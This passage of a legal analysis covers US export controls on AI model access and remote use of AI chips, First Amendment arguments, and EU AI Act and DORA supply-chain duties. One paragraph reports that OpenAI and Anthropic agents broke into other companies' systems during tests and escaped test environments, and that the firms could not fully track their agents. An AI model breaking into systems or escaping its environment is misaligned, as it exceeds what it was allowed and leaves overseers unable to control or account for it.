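When a developer sends weights to a foreign host, a copy crosses the border, which is clearly an export if the weights are a controlled item. Remote access is harder to classify because when a customer in Toronto queries a model on a server in Virginia, only the answer leaves the country.

The 2018 act defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export". In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes similar advice on rented computing power, in which BIS reasoned that its rules did not apply because the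 provider ships nothing to the user. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick signed the June letter, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

The letter nevertheless treated access to a model as a release. Commerce might argue that users can learn something about a model from its answers, since a rival who collects enough answers can train an imitation. That argument would support limits on mass copying, but an ordinary user learns nothing useful about the weights.

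A more promising argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. US export rules already cover certain hacking tools and the know-how to develop them, so sending newly written attack code to a foreign user could be an export. Mayer Brown's Mondaq article suggests that BIS may have been concerned with this kind of offensive output rather than with AI models in general. But a foreign user who asks for a recipe or a translation receives no controlled technology. The argument therefore supports requiring a licence for particular answers, or perhaps a duty to filter them, far better than it supports requiring a licence for all use.

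Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the extra power. A challenger would treat this support as an admission that BIS lacked that power, although courts give limited weight to bills that have not passed. Without waiting for Congress, BIS has since claimed some authority over remote use of advanced chips in its November 2026 rule.

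Whether remote access counts as an export determines how much of the distribution chain licensing can cover. If it doesn't, a developer can keep its weights in the United States and serve foreign customers through a foreign reseller without needing a licence for that access. Export law would then mainly restrict hosts that want their own copy of the weights. If remote access is an export, BIS can decide which resellers, and even which individual customers, a developer may supply.

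### Code, weights and the First Amendment

Developers could also argue that a licence requirement violates their freedom of speech. The argument comes from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence.

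In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals panel in California ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It reasoned that source code is expression because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. The encryption licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, meaning that speakers needed official permission before speaking. Under Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, such a system must provide a quick decision and prompt court review. The rules lacked those protections and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

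Bernstein is not binding precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the case back without deciding whether the relaxed rules were valid.

The government would rely on Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). An appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did when run. Model weights are even more functional than source code, since they consist of billions of numbers that no one reads to follow a programmer's reasoning.

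A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. A developer that sells a private copy to a host has a weaker claim, because it is delivering a working product to one customer and communicating nothing to the public. A licence requirement for closed weights is therefore easier to defend than one for open weights. The 2025 rule avoided its most serious First Amendment problem by excluding open weights.

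The June letter raised a different question because it cut off a service. Anthropic could claim that the model's answers are Anthropic's speech, but courts have not settled whether they are. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. American users could instead claim a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognized in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), a case about foreign political mail. The government would reply that the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, and that they lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, as the Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2020).

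If a court accepted that access to a model involves protected speech, the letter would be hard to defend under Bernstein's reasoning, because it relied on no published standard for approving users and the government offered no hearing before the cut-off. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the letter on these grounds.

### Objections to unpublished orders

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes legal technology and has employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must instead show a constitutional violation or a very clear breach of the department's authority, and in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025) the Supreme Court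 stressed how rarely the second kind of claim succeeds. Once Commerce lifted the controls, it could also argue that the court had nothing left to decide, though Legion could answer that Commerce might send the same letter again at any time.

A private letter also gives other companies no rule to follow. They could not tell from the June order which abilities would require a licence, or which safeguards would make a foreign host a "trusted partner". HSF Kramer's Mondaq article warns that requirements made this way are volatile and can be quickly reversed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) cites a similar concern that the opaque process would make the industry less stable and harder to invest in.

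At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that a power to switch off models overnight would harm the American companies as well as the economies that depend on them. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government's willingness to cut off foreign users so abruptly showed that its decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its own AI export programme. If foreign hosts turn to Chinese open-weight models for fear of losing American ones, licensing will have reduced American influence over those hosts.

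These objections concern the method more than the idea of a licence, and Commerce has a quicker published alternative. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category on the export control list for items that need control before officials have settled on a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used this category for software that automates the analysis of satellite images, requiring a licence for every country except Canada and taking comments after the rule was in force. A similar rule for AI could define the dangerous abilities without revealing a bypass, and could exempt hosts that keep specified filters and logs. A developer would then know before signing a contract whether it could supply a given host. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might not block such a rule if it rested on a danger other than imminent catastrophic risk.

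## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

The rule that ended the US control on model weights also created a control on the chips that run models abroad. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore without one. Large rentals of this kind now require a licence. The rule applies to foreign data centres even if they have no American owner, because their chips remain subject to US export law after delivery.

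The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on publication in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 90-day delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* applies only to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies and want to continue. They have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

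### What suppliers and data centres must do

Under the main control, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives or will give "restricted companies" access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. Here, "restricted companies" means companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

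National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, as would 334 of the newer B200. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips running constantly at that speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier developer in the state laws, but about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The TPP limit depends on speed rather than total use, so renting 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while renting 700 for five years does not.

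"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot simply avoid asking questions. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether those checks cover direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence. The same presumption would apparently apply if local privacy law forbade the data centre to disclose its customers' owners.

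These ownership questions go further than the licence test, which depends on headquarters. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A start-up with its real headquarters in Singapore and no parent company does not literally meet the definition, even if its controlling shareholder lives in Shenzhen. But Holland & Knight think that control, as well as ownership, may help determine who the ultimate parent is under the rule, so a cautious supplier would probably treat the start-up as restricted.

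Data-centre operators have their own duties after the chips arrive. If an operator starts giving restricted companies more than the permitted capacity, BIS treats the change as an "in-country transfer" of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if another company imported them. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains. The regulation binds the operator directly, whether or not its contract includes a flow-down clause.

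BIS reviews applications case by case. The main exemption covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software.

A separate requirement applies to all shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Shipments are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports monthly on the chips and the parties. The secretary of commerce can add countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials will consider how well the destination country runs its own export controls and works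 with BIS on enforcement.

BIS also announced a broad reading of a control from October 2023, which requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a restricted company.

| | New data-centre control | New five-country control | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Any foreign country |
| What triggers it | Restricted companies get more than 12 million TPP | Any shipment of advanced chips to or within the country | A restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half the data centre's computing power |
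| American-owned data centres | Covered | Exempt, with monthly reports | Covered |

### A Chinese-owned customer in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre has 2,000 H100 chips. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company asks to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model.

The subsidiary is registered in Singapore, but it is a restricted company because its ultimate parent is in China. The 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is above the threshold, and a language model is not a recommender system. The data centre therefore needs a licence before it provides the service. If it had been renting the chips to this customer before November 19, it could apply during the 90-day period.

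If the subsidiary wanted only 600 chips (9.5 million TPP), the data centre would not need a licence for that contract alone. But WilmerHale explain that BIS adds up the capacity all restricted companies receive. If the data centre already rented 200 chips to another Chinese-owned company, the total would be 12.7 million TPP and the data centre would need a licence. Moving the second customer to another building would not help if the two buildings shared work as a single system.

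Truly separate sites might each stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the capacity they provide to restricted companies, but BIS can still send a letter requiring a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk in a particular arrangement.

The 2023 control could apply to a much smaller data centre because it depends on the customer's share, not the number of chips. Suppose a data centre bought 100 chips in 2024 to rent 60 of them to the Chinese group. On BIS's reading, a supplier that knew of the plan needed a licence to sell the chips, even though 60 chips are far below the new threshold.

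If the data centre later wants to buy another 1,000 chips, its supplier will need a licence because the data centre is in Malaysia and has no American parent. The supplier will also have to ask about the Singapore customer. BIS has little direct power over the data centre or its owner, but it can block the next delivery. Installed chips will keep running, so the threat matters most to a data centre that wants to expand or buy newer models.

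### What it means for an American developer

An American developer is not a restricted company, so it can choose the Malaysian data centre as a host. It may still have to disclose information about its own customers, because the rule's introduction, as quoted by Holland & Knight, extends the control to a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for super intelligence, the government's new term for AI, and D:5 is the export-law label for the embargoed countries. So if the developer uses the Malaysian servers to sell the Singapore subsidiary access to its model, some of the data centre's capacity serves a restricted company.

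It is unclear how to measure that capacity. A strict reading would count all the chips the developer rents, because the same chips serve every customer. A milder reading would count only the share of computing power that the subsidiary uses, which would rarely come close to 758 H100s. The milder reading fits the text better because the threshold concerns access provided "to or for" restricted companies, but neither the data centre nor its chip supplier can be sure that BIS will agree.

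The data centre will therefore probably ask the developer to identify its Chinese-owned customers or promise not to serve them from Malaysia. A developer that sells through a reseller would need the same information from the reseller. Here the host has a legal reason to impose conditions on the developer, whereas in the earlier examples the developer used contracts to impose them on its host.

The developer could avoid this by serving such customers from the United States. The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have never left the country. The Singapore subsidiary could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this rule. The unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud resellers would have required identity checks and reports on large training runs there, but not a licence.

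Before signing, the developer should also find out whom else the data centre serves, because a data centre that breaks the rule may lose its supply of chips. BIS could also add it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. If the developer ships its own servers to Malaysia, it becomes an exporter and must do the customer checks itself. Its American headquarters might exempt it from the five-country requirement, but WilmerHale finds no exception to the data-centre control for facilities that American companies operate.

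None of these conditions covers how the host runs the developer's model. A host with no Chinese customers can turn off a misuse filter or delete its logs without breaking the rule. BIS could try to add safety conditions to individual chip licences, as it added certifications on customers and model weights to its January 2026 policy on sales to China. Such conditions could bind even a host that runs open-weight models, since it still needs chips. But they would apply only where a chip sale needed a licence, and BIS would have to connect model safety to national security or foreign policy.

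### The dispute over authority

The new rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power falls outside the export regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The government can try to reconcile the rule with that advice by arguing that it regulates the chips and not the rental service. Export law has long restricted what buyers do with American goods, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

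A data centre could answer that nothing has happened to its chips, since it is renting out computing power from the same machines in the same building as before the Chinese customer arrived. If a remote customer counts as the end user of a chip, the old advice is hard to explain. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition a licence would lift for a data centre already serving Chinese companies.

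BIS has the strongest case when a supplier ships new chips knowing what the data centre will do with them, because the licence then applies to an ordinary export. Its case is weaker for chips already abroad, where the only new event is a rental contract. It is weakest for rentals that began before the rule, because the data centre has changed neither its customer nor the use of the chips. Under the rule, it still faces "future export restrictions" if it continues without a licence.

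The Remote Access Security Act would expand the 2018 export-control law to cover foreign adversaries' remote access to AI chips through cloud services. BIS's support for the bill also weakens its claim that it already had the power to control such access. BIS could reply that Congress sometimes clarifies a power an agency already has, and BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law, and it will lapse at the end of the current Congress unless it passes first.

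Congress might settle part of the question in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated chip-export provisions for it in November, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. Such a ban would give BIS a much firmer legal basis but leave less room for the case-by-case licences the rule allows.

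The administration seems to have been divided over the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as a sign of a split between agencies.

BIS's reading of the 2023 control is more open to challenge because it applies to past conduct. BIS maintains that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments whose recipient or end user is a restricted company, and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes earlier guidance confirming that chips "destined for" Chinese-headquartered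 companies needed a licence anywhere in the world. A data centre operator could reasonably have read "destined for" as covering only chips that a Chinese company received, not chips it used remotely.

Companies accused of old violations could cite FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012). The Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice before the broadcasts that brief expletives or nudity could break its indecency rules. BIS would answer that the phrase "for an entity" was in the 2023 text from the start. The published advice on cloud computing makes the companies' argument strong, at least for those that relied on it openly. A court would have much less sympathy for a company that concealed its Chinese customers from its chip supplier.

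Fair notice is a defence to a penalty, so it does not help a company that wants a court to strike down the rule before any penalty is imposed. That company would face the same limits on challenging export decisions as Anthropic's customer Legion. Many data centres will probably comply or apply for a licence, since a lawsuit could take longer than they can wait for new chips.

### Nvidia's condition and the evidence of evasion

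In early November, shortly before BIS released the rule, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia can make such a demand because operators depend on it for future chips. Nvidia has also announced that some overseas cloud companies must verify where their chips are, Lau and colleagues report.

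The 51 per cent condition resembles the test that BIS now reads into the 2023 control, but it would not ensure compliance with the new threshold. If "business" means computing power, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 78 million, more than six times the limit. If "business" means revenue, the condition also matches BIS's test only loosely, because a Chinese customer on a discounted contract could use most of the chips while paying less than half of the data centre's revenue.

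Checking a chip's location would help detect smuggling but not prohibited rentals, because a customer in China can use chips remotely while they stay in a lawful data centre. To detect those rentals, Nvidia would need contracts, ownership records and perhaps data on how many chips each customer uses.

Trade patterns suggest that many chips in Southeast Asia have served Chinese demand. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened controls on China. This evidence is circumstantial, since the chips could have been used for lawful local growth, rented to Chinese companies or smuggled. Tom's Hardware mentions more direct evidence, the recent discovery of Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

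On November 23, Commerce put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated it for suspected smuggling for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Its listing shows that the United States can cut off a foreign data centre's supply without first winning in court. But the delay suggests that officials may act slowly, even against a large company they already suspect.

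Cooperation from the host country could make violations easier to detect. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two to find missing chips, because a data centre that uses far less power than its declared chips require may not contain them all, but they could not tell from power use who was renting the chips.

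### Costs for other countries

The rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five named countries. A Malaysian company must wait for a licence to expand, while an American competitor there can import the same chips once its supplier agrees to file monthly reports. BIS can defend the difference by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. But a Brazilian or Thai company that has never served a Chinese customer also needs a licence, so the rule burdens careful and careless companies alike, at least until BIS decides on their applications.

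Governments in the region have reason to cooperate, even reluctantly. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. These threats may lead governments to supervise local data centres better, but may also lead them to seek suppliers that Washington cannot control.

The rule could push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies that lose access to rented American chips will have more reason to buy Chinese ones, and data centres abroad may install Chinese hardware to keep those companies as customers. How far this happens depends on whether China can make enough competitive chips. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers already have strong reasons to use domestic hardware, and that supplying them with American chips in the meantime helps them train models that compete with American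 ones.

That reply is harder to reconcile with the administration's policy on direct sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Still, if Alibaba's 75,000 chips were H200s, they would have about 100 times the computing power that all restricted companies together may rent from one foreign data centre without a licence.

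## The European Union: duties along the supply chain, and limits on banks' choice of technology supplier

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to products that enter the EU market, wherever the companies behind them are based, whereas the American chip rule continues to apply to a product after it leaves the country. European importers and sellers of some AI products must refuse to supply any that break the rules, which limits what they can buy from foreign partners. Most of these duties do not apply to frontier models. The EU restricts the choice of partners more directly in finance, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain terms in banks' contracts with technology suppliers and can forbid a bank to use a particular supplier.

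### High-risk systems from outside the EU

The AI Act's main product rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, the importer duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

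The Act calls a company a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are established, and foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU. A Brazilian recruiter that uses an AI system to score applicants in São Paulo for a client in Lisbon would be covered, even without an office or a server in Europe.

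A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the system there, so that authorities have someone they can reach. Under the European Commission's *Article 22*, the representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the relationship and immediately tell the authorities why. The provider would then probably need a new representative before it could lawfully continue selling.

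An importer is a European company that puts a foreign company's system on the EU market under that company's name. It must check that the provider has assessed the system's conformity with the Act, written the technical documentation, attached the CE mark (the EU's product-safety label) and appointed a representative. A distributor sells the system further along the chain and, under *Article 24*, has fewer checks to make. Either must withhold the system if it has reason to think the system does not comply. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most such breaches as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

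EU law has long imposed similar duties on importers of toys and machinery. These duties amount to a conditional ban on dealing with foreign suppliers, but the condition applies to the product, not its maker. An importer in Rotterdam that rejects one Brazilian hiring system may still buy another from the same firm. The duties also suit physical goods better than online services. If the Brazilian firm sells subscriptions directly to European customers, there may be no importer, and only the provider's representative would check the paperwork.

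### Written terms with suppliers

A company that builds a high-risk system often buys the model inside it from another company. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of what a supplier might provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the weights are open.

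Suppose a software company in Munich builds a hiring tool on a model it accesses through the foreign host in the running example. The host supplies a service used in a high-risk system, so it must sign such an agreement. The developer supplied the model, so it might have to sign one too, although it has no contract with the Munich company. The article seems to be written for one builder and one supplier. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act suggest.

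The agreement has to help the builder comply with the rules on its own product, but it need not require the host to keep a misuse filter running for other customers. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

Article 25 can also transfer the provider's duties to another company. A reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, becomes its provider. So does a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then give the new one documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk. A developer can therefore avoid much of this work by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

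### Fewer chain duties for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. All providers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source releases. The provider of a model with "systemic risk", normally one above the 10^25 threshold, must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

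Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that foreign providers of these models need a representative in the EU. This representative too must resign if the provider breaks the rules. But the importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so no European reseller has to refuse a frontier model because its developer has ignored the Act.

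| | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| EU representative for a foreign provider | Required | Required, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Importers and distributors must refuse non-compliant products | Yes | No |
| Selling under one's own name makes one the provider | Yes | Probably not, without developing the model |
| Written agreement with suppliers | Required | Only if the model goes into a high-risk system |
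| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duties apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### Who is the provider when another company runs the model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, mostly through examples, who counts as a model's provider and when a model is placed on the EU market. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is the provider. A developer places a model on the EU market, for example, when it first offers the model there through a cloud service or copies it onto a customer's own servers.

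If the host in the running example is in Munich, the developer is therefore the provider, even though the host runs the model and collects the money. The host might be the provider of an AI system if it builds a chatbot on the model, but an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk and carries few duties.

The developer's duties last as long as the model is in use. The guidelines require providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout a model's "entire lifecycle", including after release. If the host turns off the misuse filter, the developer still has to manage the resulting risk. The developer could argue that it took reasonable steps by requiring the filter in the contract, but an official would probably ask whether it ever checked that the filter was on. So the EU gives developers a stronger reason to supervise their hosts than California does, where a developer's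 exposure depends largely on what it promised.

The threshold for reporting incidents is also lower than California's. The guidelines count an incident as serious if the model directly or indirectly leads to any of the harms they list, which include a single death and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospital in the example is in Lyon and a patient dies because of the attack, the developer may have to report the incident in Europe but not in California.

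This is less certain if the host and all its customers are outside the EU. The Commission could argue that the host's copy is the same model the developer sells in Europe, so the duties cover it. The developer would answer that the Act governs supply to the EU market and that this copy was never supplied there. The Commission's argument is stronger if the harm occurs in the EU, because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market.

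#### A host that changes the model

A host that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the guidelines is whether the host used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 10^26.

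A host that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must use a lower threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, that is one-thirtieth of the threshold for a host that knows the figure, so a host planning a large modification has good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either number, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. But fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals takes little computing power and can make the model much more dangerous. Since the numerical test is only indicative, the Commission could treat a host that does this as a provider under the general principle. The host would reply that it relied on the published number. Turning off a separate filter does not change the model, so it could not make the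 host a provider under either test.

#### A developer that stays out of the EU

Suppose the host is in São Paulo, builds a chatbot on the model and sells the chatbot to companies in Lisbon. The developer has never offered the model in Europe. Under the guidelines, the model still counts as placed on the EU market once the chatbot goes on sale there, and the developer counts as the provider.

The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If the host sells the chatbot in Lisbon anyway, the host becomes the model's provider. It would have to summarize training data it may never have seen and manage the risks of a model it did not train. It probably could not comply without the developer's help, so the exclusion works almost like a legal ban on selling the chatbot in the EU.

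Under the guidelines, a private restriction on partners thus has consequences in public law. The guidelines do not explain what happens if the developer knows that the host is ignoring the exclusion but continues to collect fees from it. A court might well doubt that such an exclusion was unequivocal. It is also unclear how the guidelines apply to a host that sells only access to the model, because the passage concerns companies that build the model into their own systems.

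### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, request measures such as new safeguards or a recall, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

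These powers apply to providers. If the Commission wanted a model off the Munich host's servers, it would ask the developer to recall it, and the developer would need a contractual right to make the host delete its copy. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) similarly lets a company that builds products on a model complain about the model's provider, but not about a host that only runs the model.

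The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about safety, outside testing and post-release monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate training summaries. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the Commission is applying the Act to foreign developers in practice.

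In October the office turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Some lawyers argued that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The lawyers can point to Article 2, which excludes testing before a model is placed on the market, while the official's answer fits the Act's purpose better than its wording.

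On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said a formal investigation was a possible next step, although some news reports had already used the word "investigation" in October. If developers cannot fully track agents they run themselves, they will probably know even less about copies that a host runs.

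### How DORA restricts banks' suppliers

DORA has applied since January 17, 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies in the EU. It aims to keep them running when their technology fails. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to include access to an AI model over the internet, so a bank that uses a frontier model through a host usually has to treat the host as a supplier under DORA.

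Article 28 leaves the bank fully responsible for complying with financial law, whatever it outsources. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and may sign them only with suppliers that meet appropriate security standards. It must be able to end a contract if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, or if the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the bank. Under Article 29, before outsourcing a "critical or important" function (one whose failure would seriously damage its business), the bank must also consider whether it could replace the supplier, how long the chain of subcontractors is and whether foreign law could interfere with the arrangement.

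Article 30 then prescribes the contract. Every contract must state where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and must require it to protect the data, help during an incident and cooperate with the bank's supervisors. For a critical or important function the supplier must also agree to:

- report developments that could seriously affect its service
- maintain and test emergency plans
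- take part in the bank's simulated cyberattacks
- let the bank and its supervisor inspect its premises and records
- keep providing the service during a transition period if the contract ends

Suppose a Frankfurt bank wants to use the foreign host's model to block fraudulent payments, and classifies this as a critical function. If the host refuses inspections, the bank cannot lawfully use the host's model for that purpose. The host faces no fine under DORA for refusing, but it loses the business. This amounts to a conditional ban that is enforced through the customer, without European officials having to act against the host directly.

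Control weakens further along the chain, as in other flow-down arrangements. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities proposed rules requiring banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors for critical functions. In 2025 the Commission removed that requirement because it went beyond what DORA authorized. Banks must still assess the risks of subcontracting and set conditions for it in their contracts.

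### The bar on critical suppliers without an EU subsidiary

Under Article 31, the three authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system as a whole. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how many important institutions depend on it and how easily those institutions could switch. Financial companies may use a designated supplier established outside the EU only if it has set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation.

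The subsidiary gives supervisors a local company to deal with. The supplier may still provide its services from abroad, and DORA does not require it to store data in Europe. One of the three authorities leads the oversight and can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a supplier does not cooperate with its inquiries, the authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, that is at most €1 million a day.

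The recommendations do not bind the supplier, which has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. But if it leaves a serious risk in place, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts. The lead authority can also recommend that a supplier avoid a particular subcontractor outside the EU if the arrangement would seriously threaten financial stability. DORA can therefore restrict which subcontractors a bank's supplier uses, but only through a recommendation backed by the threat of lost customers.

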